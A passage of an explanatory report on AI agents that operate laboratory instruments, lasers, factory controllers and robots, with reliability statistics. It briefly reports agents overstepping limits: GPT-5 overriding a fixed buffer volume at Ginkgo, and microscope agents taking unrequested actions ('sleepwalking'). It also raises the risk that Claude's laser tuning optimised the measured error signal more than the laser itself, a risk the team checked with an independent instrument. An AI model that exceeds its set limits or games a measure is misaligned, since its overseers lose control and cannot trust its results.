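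Smith and colleagues tried one of the best recipes on twelve other proteins, and it produced only six in large enough quantities to see with a standard laboratory stain.

Accounts of the project's size differ because the paper gives two totals: 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates for the six rounds, and 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates for the whole project. The larger total presumably includes plates outside the six rounds. The counts for the separate rounds add up to 28,008, and the paper doesn't explain why this is less than 29,527. The cost result doesn't depend on which total is right.

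Two of the 480 plates had serious design errors that the checking program missed. On one, GPT-5 overrode the fixed volume of buffer to make room for more reagents, and the wells received too much liquid. On the other, its code divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting nanolitres to microlitres, and every well contained only glucose and ribose and made no protein. An error rate below 1% is good, but it applies only to designs that had already passed the check.

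The authors, who all worked for Ginkgo or OpenAI, describe the remaining human work in the laboratory as mostly preparing, loading and unloading materials. They believe that experiments on this scale and at this speed would have been impossible without a language model, but the paper doesn't show this. Earlier groups had used machine learning on the same kind of problem, and the fairest test would be to give a conventional optimisation program the same robots, reagents and number of plates.

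### Agents that stay with the instrument

GPT-5's thinking time hardly mattered at Ginkgo, because each reaction took most of a day. Other instruments return results much sooner, so the speed and reliability of each decision matter more with them.

*How GPT‑5.6 Sol helps run quantum computing experiments* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how Beatriz Yankelevich, a graduate student at MIT, had a later OpenAI model measure a new quantum chip. The chip had six qubits, the units that hold information in a quantum computer. Researchers control qubits with microwave pulses, and they first have to find each qubit's frequency, the right pulse strength and how long the qubit retains information. Each measurement depends on the one before, so if the frequency is wrong, the pulse calibration will be wrong too. Yankelevich gave the agent written instructions for each type of measurement. The agent chose the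 settings, ran the measurement, judged the data, and either tried again or saved the result for the next step.

The agent completed a standard sequence with little help when the signals were clear. When they were weak or noisy, it took longer to find suitable settings and sometimes needed guidance from an experienced researcher. OpenAI concedes that such a researcher may also find the best settings faster, but using the agent frees people to do other work. Characterising one of these chips can take a researcher several days, and Yankelevich now leaves agents measuring overnight and checks on them by phone. OpenAI's article describes only one user of its own product and gives no success rate.

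The "AI X-ray scientist" also adapts during an experiment. Arun Bansil of Northeastern University and his team developed it with SLAC, a US national laboratory, and published it in the July 2026 issue of *Nature Machine Intelligence*. *This AI scientist can run an X-ray experiment* (Poltorak, 2026) reports that it can set up an experiment, run it and change course when necessary. *AutoXRD* (2026), another paper on X-ray agents, describes the system more narrowly, as focused on aligning the hardware of a beamline, the station where X-rays meet a sample. It groups the system with agents that handle only one part of the work.

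Aligning a crystal is a reasonable job for an agent that decides each step as it goes. X-rays scatter from a crystal in a pattern of spots, which researchers use to work out how its atoms are arranged. To get a good pattern, they have to move the crystal into the beam and turn it to known angles. Nobody knows exactly how a new crystal sits on its mount, so the next movement has to depend on the first spots. A fixed list of movements cannot adapt in this way, although a conventional search program might. Poltorak presents the work as the first step towards self-driving laboratories, which is surprising because Adam was choosing and running its own experiments more than fifteen years ago.

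An agent that stays involved can also talk to the people using the equipment. *EAA* (2026) counts this as one of the two main advantages of agents that can operate a beamline's motors, shutters and detectors, along with relieving staff of repetitive work. Visiting researchers, who often have little experience of the beamline, can ask for a scan in ordinary words instead of being limited to the options a script's author thought of.

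Some agents keep written instructions from one session to the next without turning them into a script. *Operating advanced scientific instruments with AI agents that learn on the job* (2025) describes agents at an X-ray beamline and a robotic materials station. At the robotic station, users explained procedures as they went, and the system stored each instruction for an agent to look up later. This saves people from repeating themselves, but the agent still has to find the right instruction and apply it correctly each time, so the procedure is less predictable than a script.

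### How a laser loses its lock

QuEra took the opposite approach and used an agent to write a program that would run without the agent. The company's quantum computers store information in single atoms and control the atoms with lasers. Each laser has to hold its frequency to roughly one part in a trillion. Temperature, vibration and air pressure constantly shift the frequency, and feedback circuits correct it. A laser is "locked" while the feedback keeps it at the right frequency.

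QuEra's *AI Laser Locking for Quantum Computers* explains that no single adjuster can set the laser's frequency precisely enough, so several work together. A filter makes the coarsest corrections, and a second optical component, called an etalon, makes finer ones. A piezo, which changes length slightly with the voltage across it, makes the smallest and fastest corrections. The filter and etalon let the laser settle only at certain frequencies, called modes, so they do not change its frequency smoothly.

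A strong disturbance can push the laser into a neighbouring mode, too far for the fine adjusters to correct. Returning the coarse filter to its old setting does not restore the right mode, because the wrong one is also stable, and the laser still looks locked. To recover it, an expert moves the coarse control past the point where the laser leaves the wrong mode, quickly eases off to catch the right one, and then checks the frequency against an absolute reference. This takes 5 to 10 minutes, plus a drive to the laboratory if the lock breaks at night.

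### Hundreds of recoveries on a real laser

QuEra already had software for common disturbances. For rarer and more severe ones, four specialists had written a script that copied a person's steps at the bench. According to noze, it worked 58% of the time and took about 150 seconds per attempt. The script handled only the failures the specialists had listed in advance, according to QuEra's press release (2026).

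The company then gave Claude the same problem through MHS, on a testbed with about $0.7 million of equipment and within limits set by people. Noze describes how four separate copies of Claude divided the work. One proposed a way to make recovery faster or more reliable. Another wrote the idea into the script, and a third disturbed the live laser, ran the script and logged every step. The fourth read the log and decided what to change. They repeated this hundreds of times, much of it overnight, although some experiments stayed paused until morning because Claude was waiting for someone to approve an action.

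Claude's main improvement was replacing the fixed sequence with a decision tree. The new script reads the instruments first and chooses its actions based on the readings. If the frequency has barely moved, it adjusts only one or two controls. If the laser has jumped to another mode, it runs the full recovery. By the morning, the script succeeded 96% of the time, in about six seconds.

QuEra then tested the finished script with no agent involved. Over 700 trials, engineers caused seven types of disturbance and gave the script no information about which one had occurred. It recovered the correct lock 695 times, or 99.3%. The script fixed the easier faults in between 0.9 and 5.4 seconds, while the hardest took it 10 to 14. In the other five trials, the script reported the failure. Accurate failure reports matter because a laser locked to the wrong mode appears to be working normally, and after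 a false report of success, the computer would keep producing bad results.

A 95% confidence interval gives a sense of how far chance could have affected that rate. With *p* for the observed success rate, *n* for the number of trials and *z* = 1.96, the Wilson formula for the interval is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 695 successes in 700 trials, this gives about 98.3% to 99.7%. Even the lower end is far above 58%, so luck in the new trials doesn't explain the improvement.

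However, the formula assumes that the trials were independent, and the five failures were not. QuEra traced all five to a single equipment condition, which it regards as separate from the software. The script might have had no failures without that condition, or fifty if it had lasted longer. The true reliability depends largely on how often such conditions arise, and 700 trials on one testbed contain about one example. The interval is therefore too narrow as a forecast for other machines. Equipment failures also still matter to customers, because a computer whose laser stays unlocked can't run, whatever the cause.

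elmerdata also reports that the laser jumped modes 43 times by itself during the pilot and recovered automatically each time. These faults are more realistic because nobody chose them, but there were few of them. A system with a success rate of only 93% would still have about a 4% chance of recovering from all 43.

Claude's share of the improvement is harder to determine. Noze and elmerdata don't report how many trials the 58% is based on. The specialists also wrote their script by hand, while Claude could test each version on the laser all night. With the same automatic testing, the specialists might have closed part of the gap, though they would have had to sit through hundreds of trials or write more software to manage them. Claude's advantage probably came in large part from doing this tedious work.

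Anthropic and QuEra also disagree about how long the old script took to write. Anthropic reports several months in its account of the pilot, while QuEra reports two to three weeks. One figure might cover the whole period and the other only the time spent working, but neither company explains the difference. QuEra's figure is the more cautious one to use because it makes the time saved by the agent smaller.

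### Tuning the lock

QuEra next had Claude improve the quality of the lock. The feedback circuits have twelve settings that determine how strongly they respond to an error, to its accumulation over time and to its rate of change. The laser drifts if the response is too weak and oscillates if it is too strong. The settings also interact, so adjusting one can spoil another.

According to noze's summary of Anthropic's account of the pilot, Claude ran 363 experiments over 16 unattended hours, or about one every two and a half minutes. The error signal in the feedback circuit fell from 15.7 to 1.55 millivolts, a tenfold improvement on the specialist's earlier tuning. QuEra reports a fivefold reduction in noise. Elmerdata suggests the two companies may be describing different quantities, since QuEra's figure is for the noise left in the laser's frequency.

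A separate test is more informative than either figure. Claude had been trying to reduce the error signal, and an optimiser can improve a measurement more than the thing being measured. So the specialist retuned the laser from scratch without seeing Claude's settings, and the team compared both results on an instrument that Claude could not influence. The press release opens with the claim that Claude held the laser steadier than a specialist's manual tune. Further down, it reports that Claude's settings matched the specialist's on this instrument and corrected a flaw that the manual tune had left. The safer reading is that the two performed about equally. Even so, Claude did the job overnight without supervision, and at the second wavelength it finished in one night what normally takes weeks.

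### Using both arrangements

QuEra uses a script for recovery and keeps the agent for tuning. Recovery is urgent and happens repeatedly, and the script it runs is the same one that passed 700 trials. Tuning is occasional and can take all night. Each new wavelength may need different settings, so a script that reused the old ones would be of little use.

Ginkgo divided the work differently, but its agent also did the part that kept changing. The agent chose new mixtures because each round involved a new question, while fixed programs handled the liquids because those movements stayed the same on every plate.

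Some experiments need both fresh decisions and fast execution. In a trapped-ion experiment, electric fields hold charged atoms in place while lasers act on them in pulses that can last only millionths of a second. A language model is far too slow to choose each pulse in real time. In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), an agent instead writes the control code, and the system enforces limits on what that code may do. The agent can change the program between runs, and the program controls the timing within each run. This avoids the delay but is less predictable than QuEra's script, because a newly written program has not been through hundreds of trials.

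A tested script can also go out of date as parts age and engineers replace them. QuEra ran all 700 of its trials on one testbed. If recoveries start to fail, the agent can return to the laser, test changes and write a new version. QuEra would then have to run the trials again, because the old results would not apply to that version.

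## Robots and production machines in factories

Factories split control between slower and faster systems, as QuEra did with its laser. Software that plans the week's production sends targets down to controllers that react within milliseconds. An agent can plan, program and adjust production at roughly the pace it works in a laboratory, but to move a robot it has to leave the fastest decisions to other software.

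### Layers of factory control

In a factory that presses steel brackets for cars, for example, planning software works out how many brackets customers need by Friday and how much steel to order. An execution system assigns the job to a particular press and tracks the batch. Operators watch the press through a supervisory system, which displays measurements and alarms and lets them change settings such as the pressing force.

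A programmable logic controller (PLC), a type of industrial computer, runs the press. It reads the sensors, works through its program and switches its outputs in fixed, fast cycles. Robots and computer-controlled cutting machines have similar controllers that also calculate the path of the arm or tool. At the lowest layer, an electronic drive compares each motor's current, speed and position with their targets and corrects any difference.

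| Layer | Example of a decision | Typical response time | What a language model can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | How many brackets to make this week | Hours to weeks | Draft or revise the plan |
| Execution and scheduling | Which press takes the next job | Minutes to hours | Reschedule after a breakdown |
| Supervision | Whether to raise the pressing force | Seconds to minutes | Change settings, if the decision can wait |
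| PLC or machine controller | When to stop the conveyor | 1 to 100 milliseconds | Write the program beforehand |
| Motor drive | How much current the motor needs now | 0.05 to 1 millisecond | Suggest tuning settings between runs |

If a language model takes two seconds to choose an action, a conveyor moving at half a metre per second carries a part one metre in that time. A programmable logic controller with a 10-millisecond cycle would detect the part within about 5 millimetres of travel. A drive that corrects its motor's current 16,000 times a second would make 32,000 corrections in those two seconds.

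The delay is also unpredictable. Engineers can calculate the longest time a PLC will take to react, but the time a model takes to reply depends on how long it reasons and how busy the network is. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on a Massachusetts Institute of Technology website, identifies both as causes of the gaps between a model's commands to a robot.

In one test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took over the walking of a four-legged robot at 50 commands a second, which allows 20 milliseconds for each. The model could not reason fast enough, and the run lasted five seconds, according to *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

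### Programs, schedules and settings

An agent can still influence the fast layers by writing their programs in advance. Suppose an engineer asks for a conveyor that runs while a part is waiting and the guard is shut. In Structured Text, a standard PLC language, an agent could write this as one line:

`Conveyor := PartWaiting AND GuardClosed;`

The line does what the engineer asked, but it is dangerous. If someone opens the guard to clear a jam, the conveyor will restart as soon as the guard closes, even if that person is still reaching in from the other side. Engineers normally require someone to press the start button again after such a stop. The engineer didn't ask for this, perhaps because any controls engineer would take it for granted.

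Testing catches some of these mistakes. An agent can compile its program, run it against a simulated conveyor and correct what fails. Engineers can also use a model checker, a program that searches another program's possible states for one that breaks a stated rule. The line above would pass the rule "the conveyor never runs with the guard open". It would fail only if someone had also written a rule about restarting. Once an engineer loads the program, the PLC repeats it, including any mistakes, every few milliseconds without the agent.

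Cutting machines raise a similar problem. Their programs list tool movements, cutting speeds and feed rates, and the basic calculations are simple. For a cutter of diameter *D* millimetres and a cutting speed of *v* metres per minute, the spindle should turn at

*n* = 1,000*v* / (π*D*)

revolutions per minute. A 10-millimetre cutter at 100 metres per minute needs about 3,180. If it has four teeth and should advance 0.05 millimetres per tooth, the machine moves it at about 640 millimetres per minute. An agent can do this sum and write the program, but the drawing of the part won't tell it how worn the cutter is or where the operator has put the clamps. Units matter too. A program written in millimetres but run in inches sends the tool 25.4 times too far. GPT-5 made a conversion error at Ginkgo and lost one plate of reactions, while the same slip on a milling machine could drive the cutter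 into a clamp.

Process plants, such as refineries and chemical works, suit the pace of a language model better. A tank of liquid may need many minutes to respond to a change in heating, and an ordinary controller handles the moment-to-moment corrections. Most such controllers use a version of this formula, where *e* is the gap between the target and the measured temperature and *u* is the heating power:

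*u*(*t*) = *K*ₚ*e*(*t*) + *K*ᵢ∫*e*(*t*)d*t* + *K*d d*e*(*t*)/d*t*

The three constants are the kind of settings that Claude tuned on QuEra's laser. An agent can change them or the target, wait for the effect and try again. A night of bad settings would do much less harm to a laser than to a chemical reactor, so a plant would have good reason to make an agent try its changes in a simulation first, or to allow it only small steps.

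Scheduling probably carries the least physical risk of these uses. Factories already have optimisation programs that put jobs in a good order, and a language model is unlikely to beat them at finding that order. But unlike them, it can read a message that press 3 will be out of action until Thursday, enter that as a constraint and run the optimiser again.

None of the six early MHS projects that Anthropic described took place on a production line. Doosan Robotics is testing MHS with its robot arms for automated quality checks and for coordinating several robots, but Anthropic gives no results. That leaves QuEra's laser as the MHS pilot closest to a production machine, but its results may not carry over to a factory where many machines depend on one another and an engineer can't spend a night deliberately disturbing them.

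### How images and an instruction become movements

A conventional industrial robot repeats positions that someone programmed. This works well when every part arrives in the same place. Loose brackets in a bin are harder to pick up because each sits at a different angle and may be under another.

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a verbal instruction, such as "put the bracket in the third container", into robot movements. It usually also receives the current positions of the robot's joints. The model cuts each image into small patches and converts the patches and words into lists of numbers. A neural network of the type used in language models then relates these lists to one another, so that the word "bracket" affects which patches matter for the next movement.

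The output is also a list of numbers. For a simple arm, they might set how far the hand moves in three directions, how far it rotates around three axes and how far the gripper closes. One design divides each range into 256 steps, and the model picks a step much as a language model picks its next word. If the hand can move up to 10 centimetres either way, each step is about 0.8 millimetres. Other designs produce continuous values, which suit fine movements better.

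These models are smaller and faster than the largest language models, but many still can't run fast enough to produce each command separately, so they predict a short sequence instead. If a robot takes 50 commands a second and the model predicts 50 at a time, the model has to run only once a second. The robot's own controller converts hand positions into joint angles, and the motor drives move the joints to those angles. Predicting in sequences makes the robot slower to react when a part slips halfway through one, so designers often have the model predict again before the old sequence ends.

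The training data come largely from people. The creator of a set of test tasks for humanoid robots explains the usual method in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*: someone operates the robot remotely through the task hundreds of times, and a model learns from the recordings. In its simplest form, training adjusts the model to reduce the average of

‖*a* − π(*o*, *l*)‖²

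where *o* is what the cameras and joint sensors recorded, *l* is the instruction, *a* is the movement the person made and π(*o*, *l*) is the movement the model predicts. The weakness of this method is that small errors add up. A slightly wrong movement puts the hand somewhere no demonstrator ever put it, and the next prediction is then likely to be worse. Recordings in which people recover from mistakes help with this.

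Training on more demonstrations has also made some hardware unnecessary. The task creator had expected robots to need force sensors to insert a key or spread peanut butter. The company Physical Intelligence got robots to do both using only cameras, apparently by training on more video.

Google DeepMind adds a second model, Gemini Robotics ER, which plans the whole job and keeps track of it. Among other things, this model determines when one step is finished and the next can begin. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, version 2 identified such moments with 91.3% accuracy and was off by 0.96 seconds on average. A one-second error matters a great deal when the robot is pouring coffee, which is Google's example, but hardly at all once a bracket is in its container.

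### Picking car parts at Mercedes-Benz

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the model of that name as Google DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model and described a trial with Mercedes-Benz and Apptronik, a maker of humanoid robots. Apptronik's Apollo 2 worked on existing production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, according to a Chinese news report on the announcement, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026). The robot took metal brackets from bulk bins in the order they were needed on the line and put each into the matching container. Gemini Robotics ER followed the workflow, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands.

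The robot completed this picking and sorting task successfully 96% of the time, but it is unclear from the reports whether that figure is for single brackets or whole sets. If it is for single brackets and a set contains ten, the robot would complete only about 66% of sets without an error. If it is for sets of ten, the robot handled each bracket correctly about 99.6% of the time.

凤凰网科技 notes that DeepMind didn't disclose the number of trials, how long the task took or whether the robot kept up with the line. The success rate is 96% for both 24 successes out of 25 and 960 out of 1,000, but the Wilson formula used earlier for QuEra's laser gives a 95% interval of about 80% to 99% for the first and 95% to 97% for the second. Without a time per bracket, outsiders can't compare the robot with a person or a simpler machine. Safety standards that limit a robot's speed near people could slow it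 further.

According to *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026), Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of additional training had improved the model markedly and that performance fell only slightly on the real line. This is encouraging because robots often do worse when the lighting, bins and parts differ from those in training. However, the additional training means that the 96% applies to a model prepared for this job. Google DeepMind's earlier Gemini Robotics 2 had far more uneven results on general tasks. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists success rates of 92% for unscrewing a light bulb, 36% for screwing one in and 32% for a task with a dustpan.

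The new version did better than its predecessor in laboratory tests on more than 200 real tasks, from serving food with tongs to pipetting liquids. DeepMind reports success rates 30% to 100% higher, depending on the type of task, and work 20% to 30% faster. Doubling a 36% success rate would still leave more than a quarter of attempts failing. The Mercedes-Benz trial is still a proof of concept and has not yet shown that the robot can do the job shift after shift.

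### General language models as robot operators

General language models can also direct robots without separate training on the task. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested this in simulation with a Unitree G1, a humanoid that has 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models worked as coding agents. Each had five practice attempts at a task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then scored on ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts, for a total of 100 scored episodes per model across ten tasks.

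OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of them, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Artificial Analysis judged success mainly by the final result. A box had to rest on the right shelf with the robot's hands away from it. In a task that resembles factory assembly, the robot had to fit a part fully onto a cart brought by a conveyor and let go. To pass the coffee task, it had to get at least 150 millilitres of water through the filter and spill no more than 5%.

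The average combines very different results. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed on the conveyor, a toy piano or an abacus, and every model completed every walking task. Those four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes, and it succeeded in only 21 of 60 attempts at the other six. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model got all the laundry into the washing machine. A model that is reliable at one assembly job may therefore still fail at handling cloth.

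Real robots are harder to control. The robotics company XDOF had language models operate two-armed robots on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and people labelled the failed grasps and collisions. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It also tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt. No model had unfolded the shirt in 143 earlier attempts.

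Precise contact between parts seems to have been a particular weakness of the earlier model. In tests described by 机器之心, GPT-6 Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. The model chose positions for the gripper, and ordinary software calculated the joint angles. Fitting the puzzle piece requires millimetre accuracy and some sense of how hard the piece pushes back, as does much factory assembly.

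Results also depend on which decisions the model makes. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, found that earlier models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised an already trained controller. Still, giving the model only high-level choices may not work well. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot. When the model picked from a menu of ready-made motions described in text, it succeeded 25% of the time on an easy test. When it worked from camera images and directed the movements itself, it succeeded 90% of the time on a harder test, compared with 30% for conventional control software. A menu may leave out the small correction that a particular object needs. Having the model direct the movements also required adjustments for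 its slowness and cost about $5 per attempt.

Robot models have improved quickly since the summer. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several robot benchmarks and ranks two general language models above every model built specifically for robots. On five benchmarks Playground has tracked since January 2025, the best system completes 43% of tasks at least four times out of five, up from 25% three months earlier. Playground, which evaluates robot models for their makers, says robots are still slow and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

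### How reliable a production line needs to be

A success rate that looks high in a test can cause frequent interruptions in a factory. A robot that handles one bracket a minute with a 96% success rate would fail on 40 of every 1,000 brackets, or once every 25 minutes on average. If a person needed two minutes to fix each failure, they would spend 80 minutes on fixes over nearly 17 hours of production. The robot could still save a lot of work, but only if it detected its own failures and someone was always close enough to help.

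Long jobs are less forgiving. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and failures are independent, the chance of completing *n* steps without a failure is *p*ⁿ. For a job of 50 steps:

| Success per step | Jobs completed without a failure | Failed jobs per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 13% | 870 |
| 99% | 61% | 395 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 49 |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 5 |

To finish 99% of such jobs, the robot could fail at no more than about one step in 5,000. Thirty attempts per task are too few to distinguish a robot that reliable from one that fails at one step in 100, because both would probably get a perfect or nearly perfect score.

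Retrying helps if the robot can detect that something went wrong. A second attempt with the same 96% chance of success would reduce the 40 exceptions per 1,000 to fewer than two. But the second attempt often fails for the same reason as the first, for example because the bracket is bent or the bin is empty. A robot that puts the wrong bracket in a container without detecting the error won't try again, and the error remains until a worker further down the line finds a part that doesn't fit.

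## How physical work goes wrong and how errors are caught

Laboratory errors can be harder to notice than a misplaced part, such as a bracket that a robot has put in the wrong container. The product of laboratory work is often a number, and a wrong number can look just like a right one. A protein assay, for example, can fail at five points. The agent may plan the wrong dilution, or plan the right one but send the wrong command, perhaps by confusing millilitres with microlitres. The pipette may draw up air instead of liquid. Water may evaporate from the well and change the reading. The agent may also draw the wrong conclusion from accurate readings.

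A check that catches errors from one source usually misses errors from others, so it helps to know where an error arose. Software can block a command that would overfill a well, but it can't detect that a pipette drew air without a sensor.

### Wrong plans and wrong commands

Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, looked for planning mistakes in a system of agents that turns a chemist's request into instructions for a large liquid handler (*AutoLabs*, 2025). They wrote a correct procedure by hand for each of five test experiments and compared the agents' procedures with these.

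One request was for a set of electrolytes, each with a final volume of 500 microlitres and containing up to 1% of an additive, ethylene carbonate. The additive came in a stock solution that was only 1% ethylene carbonate, so the robot has to add 300 microlitres of stock to reach 0.6%. Agents using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering, treated the stock as pure additive. That assumption would give a dose of 3 microlitres and make the solution a hundred times too weak. The liquid handler would report no error, because it can dispense 3 microlitres.

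Even an expert reviewer can miss wrong commands. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that an expert systems engineer who worked with the agents didn't notice that some stirring commands were missing and some caps were assigned to the wrong plate. The engineer also missed an unintended delay that disabled a timed experiment. An extra pause can ruin such an experiment even if every chemical and amount is right.

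The researchers ran 20 versions of the system ten times on each experiment. They scored the steps and the amounts separately. If *aᵢ* is the correct amount of a chemical in a vial, *âᵢ* is the amount in the agents' procedure and *N* is the number of amounts compared, the error is:

√((1/*N*) Σ(*âᵢ* − *aᵢ*)²) / (*a*ₘₐₓ − *a*ₘᵢₙ)

The best version's amounts were typically off by about 3% of the range between the smallest and largest correct amounts (an error of 0.03). The choice of model mattered most. Replacing GPT-4o with o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason step by step, cut the error by 75% when one agent did all the work and by 83% when several agents divided it.

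Many versions also checked their own procedures before finishing. In a guided check, the model answered narrow questions about common mistakes, such as whether the procedure used the right arrangement of vials. In an unguided check, it reread the request, the conversation and the procedure for errors, and repeated this up to five times. Guided checks did more to correct the steps, while unguided checks did more to correct the amounts, more than halving the error in most versions. But *AutoLabs* acknowledges that the unguided checks always used a reasoning model, so the improvement may have come from the better model rather than the open-ended checking.

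Some mistakes came from how the agents used their tools. One tool calculated a solution's concentration using the strength given in the solution's name. An agent passed it "ammonia" instead of "28% ammonia", so the tool returned the wrong concentration. Other mistakes came from missing information. The agents often left out settings such as stirring, apparently because their instructions didn't give suitable ranges for the machine. A model that was never given a setting such as shaker speed can't find it by rereading its procedure.

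Comparing the agents' steps with only one correct procedure can also exaggerate their errors. In the ammonia experiment, the agents added water and ammonia last, while the researchers added them first, and both orders are chemically valid. When the researchers allowed for this, agreement on the order of steps rose from 0.61 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match.

Rock-Torcivia reports that the expert's answers to the agent's questions made the procedures much more accurate, but answers from people without that expertise made them less accurate than they were when an automatic reply told the agent to use its best judgement. A laboratory therefore can't assume that a procedure is safer to run because someone answered the agent's questions.

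GPT-4o and o3-mini are now far behind the best models, which probably make fewer arithmetic and reading mistakes. The tests also focused mainly on planning, and the robot fully carried out only two of the five experiments, so the results provide little evidence about what happens after a correct command reaches a machine.

### Bubbles at Genentech

At Genentech, Claude was looking for the best speed at which to pipette a thick protein solution. Its command was correct, but the solution formed bubbles. Bubbles change how much liquid the pipette draws and cause false readings in the sensors that find the liquid's surface. They also distort the plate reader's final measurement, as noze explains.

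Claude received an error and tried again in the same well with different settings. The retry stirred the solution and made more bubbles, which worsened the problem. Genentech's researchers then told Claude that the error had a physical cause, and that it should move to a clean well and mix less. Claude did so for the rest of the run, and the lesson became part of reusable instructions for handling liquids.

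Retrying was a reasonable first response. In the same pilot, Claude recovered without help when the machine failed to pick up a pipette tip. That failure usually leaves the tip where it was, so a second attempt has a fair chance of working. But a failed attempt to draw a foaming liquid changes the liquid, so a retry starts under different conditions.

Equipment makers already know about such problems. Agilent's *Assay development guidelines* advise against mixing in a well that the machine will draw from several times. The software calculates the mixing volume from the well's starting volume, so it may later try to draw more liquid than is left and introduce bubbles. An MHS driver could include this warning as a tag, but an agent would still have to recognise that the error it had just received was the problem described in the warning.

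The pilot tested only water and one protein solution, so the reusable lesson may not apply to other liquids, which may foam for different reasons. Moving to a clean well also doesn't help if the whole sample is in one well.

Similarly, QuEra found that Claude couldn't diagnose faults in the laser's hardware. QuEra attributes this to Claude understanding the equipment through its software rather than physically. Anthropic says Claude's physical reasoning still needs expert oversight because Claude learns about the physical world through text and images.

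### Knowledge and laboratory skill

Claude could probably have explained why protein solutions foam if asked. *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, a 2025 study in *Nature Communications*, tested how well this kind of knowledge predicts practical ability. Mandal and colleagues connected several language models to an atomic force microscope, which measures a surface by moving a very fine tip across it. The tip sits on a flexible lever, and the lever's bending shows the height of the surface to within a fraction of a nanometre.

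The researchers wrote 100 tasks that ranged from finding instructions in the manual to designing an experiment, operating the microscope and analysing the image. Models that did very well on written questions about materials science did poorly at the microscope. Small changes in the wording of a task affected the results. Some agents took actions that nobody had requested, which the researchers called "sleepwalking".

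An agent operating a microscope has to decide which facts to look for, use the right function and detect poor images, whereas a written question usually contains the facts needed to answer it. A model that can describe a good image can still choose the wrong setting for getting one.

The models in the study date from 2024, so their scores don't show what current models can do. The study also tested too few models to establish how closely the two abilities are correlated in general. But it does show that a laboratory shouldn't choose an agent by its score on written questions. It is better to test the agent on the job it will do, using the instrument it will control.

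### Evaporation at Tetsuwan

Tetsuwan measured 9,143 dispenses, covering 300 types of transfer and four liquids, to predict how precisely a liquid handler would make each type of transfer. Its software needs these predictions to convert a general protocol into commands for a particular machine.

A common way to measure such small volumes is to dispense a dye and see how much light each well absorbs. Agilent (2024) describes testing one of its liquid handlers this way. It compared the absorbance of each well with that of known volumes from 0.1 to 2.5 microlitres, then calculated precision by dividing the standard deviation by the mean. This works only if differences between the readings come from the pipetting.

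About a third of the variation in Tetsuwan's readings came from evaporation at the edges of the plates, elmerdata reports. Wells at the edge lose water faster than wells in the middle, so two wells that receive the same volume can later give different readings. The effect is well known, but its size surprised the company. The equipment had worked properly during the run, and Tetsuwan discovered the problem only when it analysed the data.

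The size of the resulting error depends on what "a third of the variation" means. If it means a third of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean), and pipetting caused all the rest independently, then:

σ²(measured) = σ²(pipetting) + σ²(evaporation)

The standard deviation due to pipetting is then √(2/3), or about 82%, of the measured one. The liquid handler would have appeared about 22% less precise than it was, and software that relied on the measured value might have avoided transfers that the machine could make precisely enough.

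Tetsuwan subtracted the background reading, filled the wells to the same starting volume and excluded readings spoiled by bubbles. It also randomised the order of the dispenses. If a machine always fills the edge wells first, they have the longest time to evaporate, and a difference caused by position or waiting can look like a difference between types of transfer. The company says most of the work went into designing the experiments rather than the predictive model.

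The refined model predicted precision about 12% better than the manufacturer's specification did. The final test compared the two on 45 sessions that Tetsuwan had kept out of the model's training data. Tetsuwan reports that the model did better on 33 of them, while Anthropic reports 31.

Their significance figures don't agree either. A sign test asks how likely such a lopsided result would be if each session were a coin toss. For *w* wins out of 45, the two-sided probability is:

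*p* = 2 × Σ C(45, *k*) / 2⁴⁵, summed from *k* = *w* to 45

Elmerdata calculated 0.0025 for 33 wins, close to Tetsuwan's figure of 0.003, so Tetsuwan's numbers are at least consistent with each other. For 31 wins, the result is about 0.016, much higher than the 0.001 Anthropic reports. Both counts favour the refined model, so the discrepancy affects confidence in the underlying records more than it affects the finding.

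### The A-Lab's disputed materials

In 2023, machines at the A-Lab appear to have worked correctly, but outside chemists disputed what the machines had made. Szymanski and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the laboratory had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. They chose the targets with the help of computer calculations that predicted which compounds would be stable.

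The A-Lab identified its products by how they scattered X-rays. Software compared the angles at which each powder scattered most strongly with the angles expected for the predicted compound.

The predictions assumed that each element occupied its own positions in the crystal. In real crystals, similar elements often share positions at random. The ordered and disordered forms can have nearly the same X-ray pattern, differing mainly in a few weak extra peaks from the ordered form. Software that considers only ordered structures may therefore misidentify a known disordered compound as a new ordered one.

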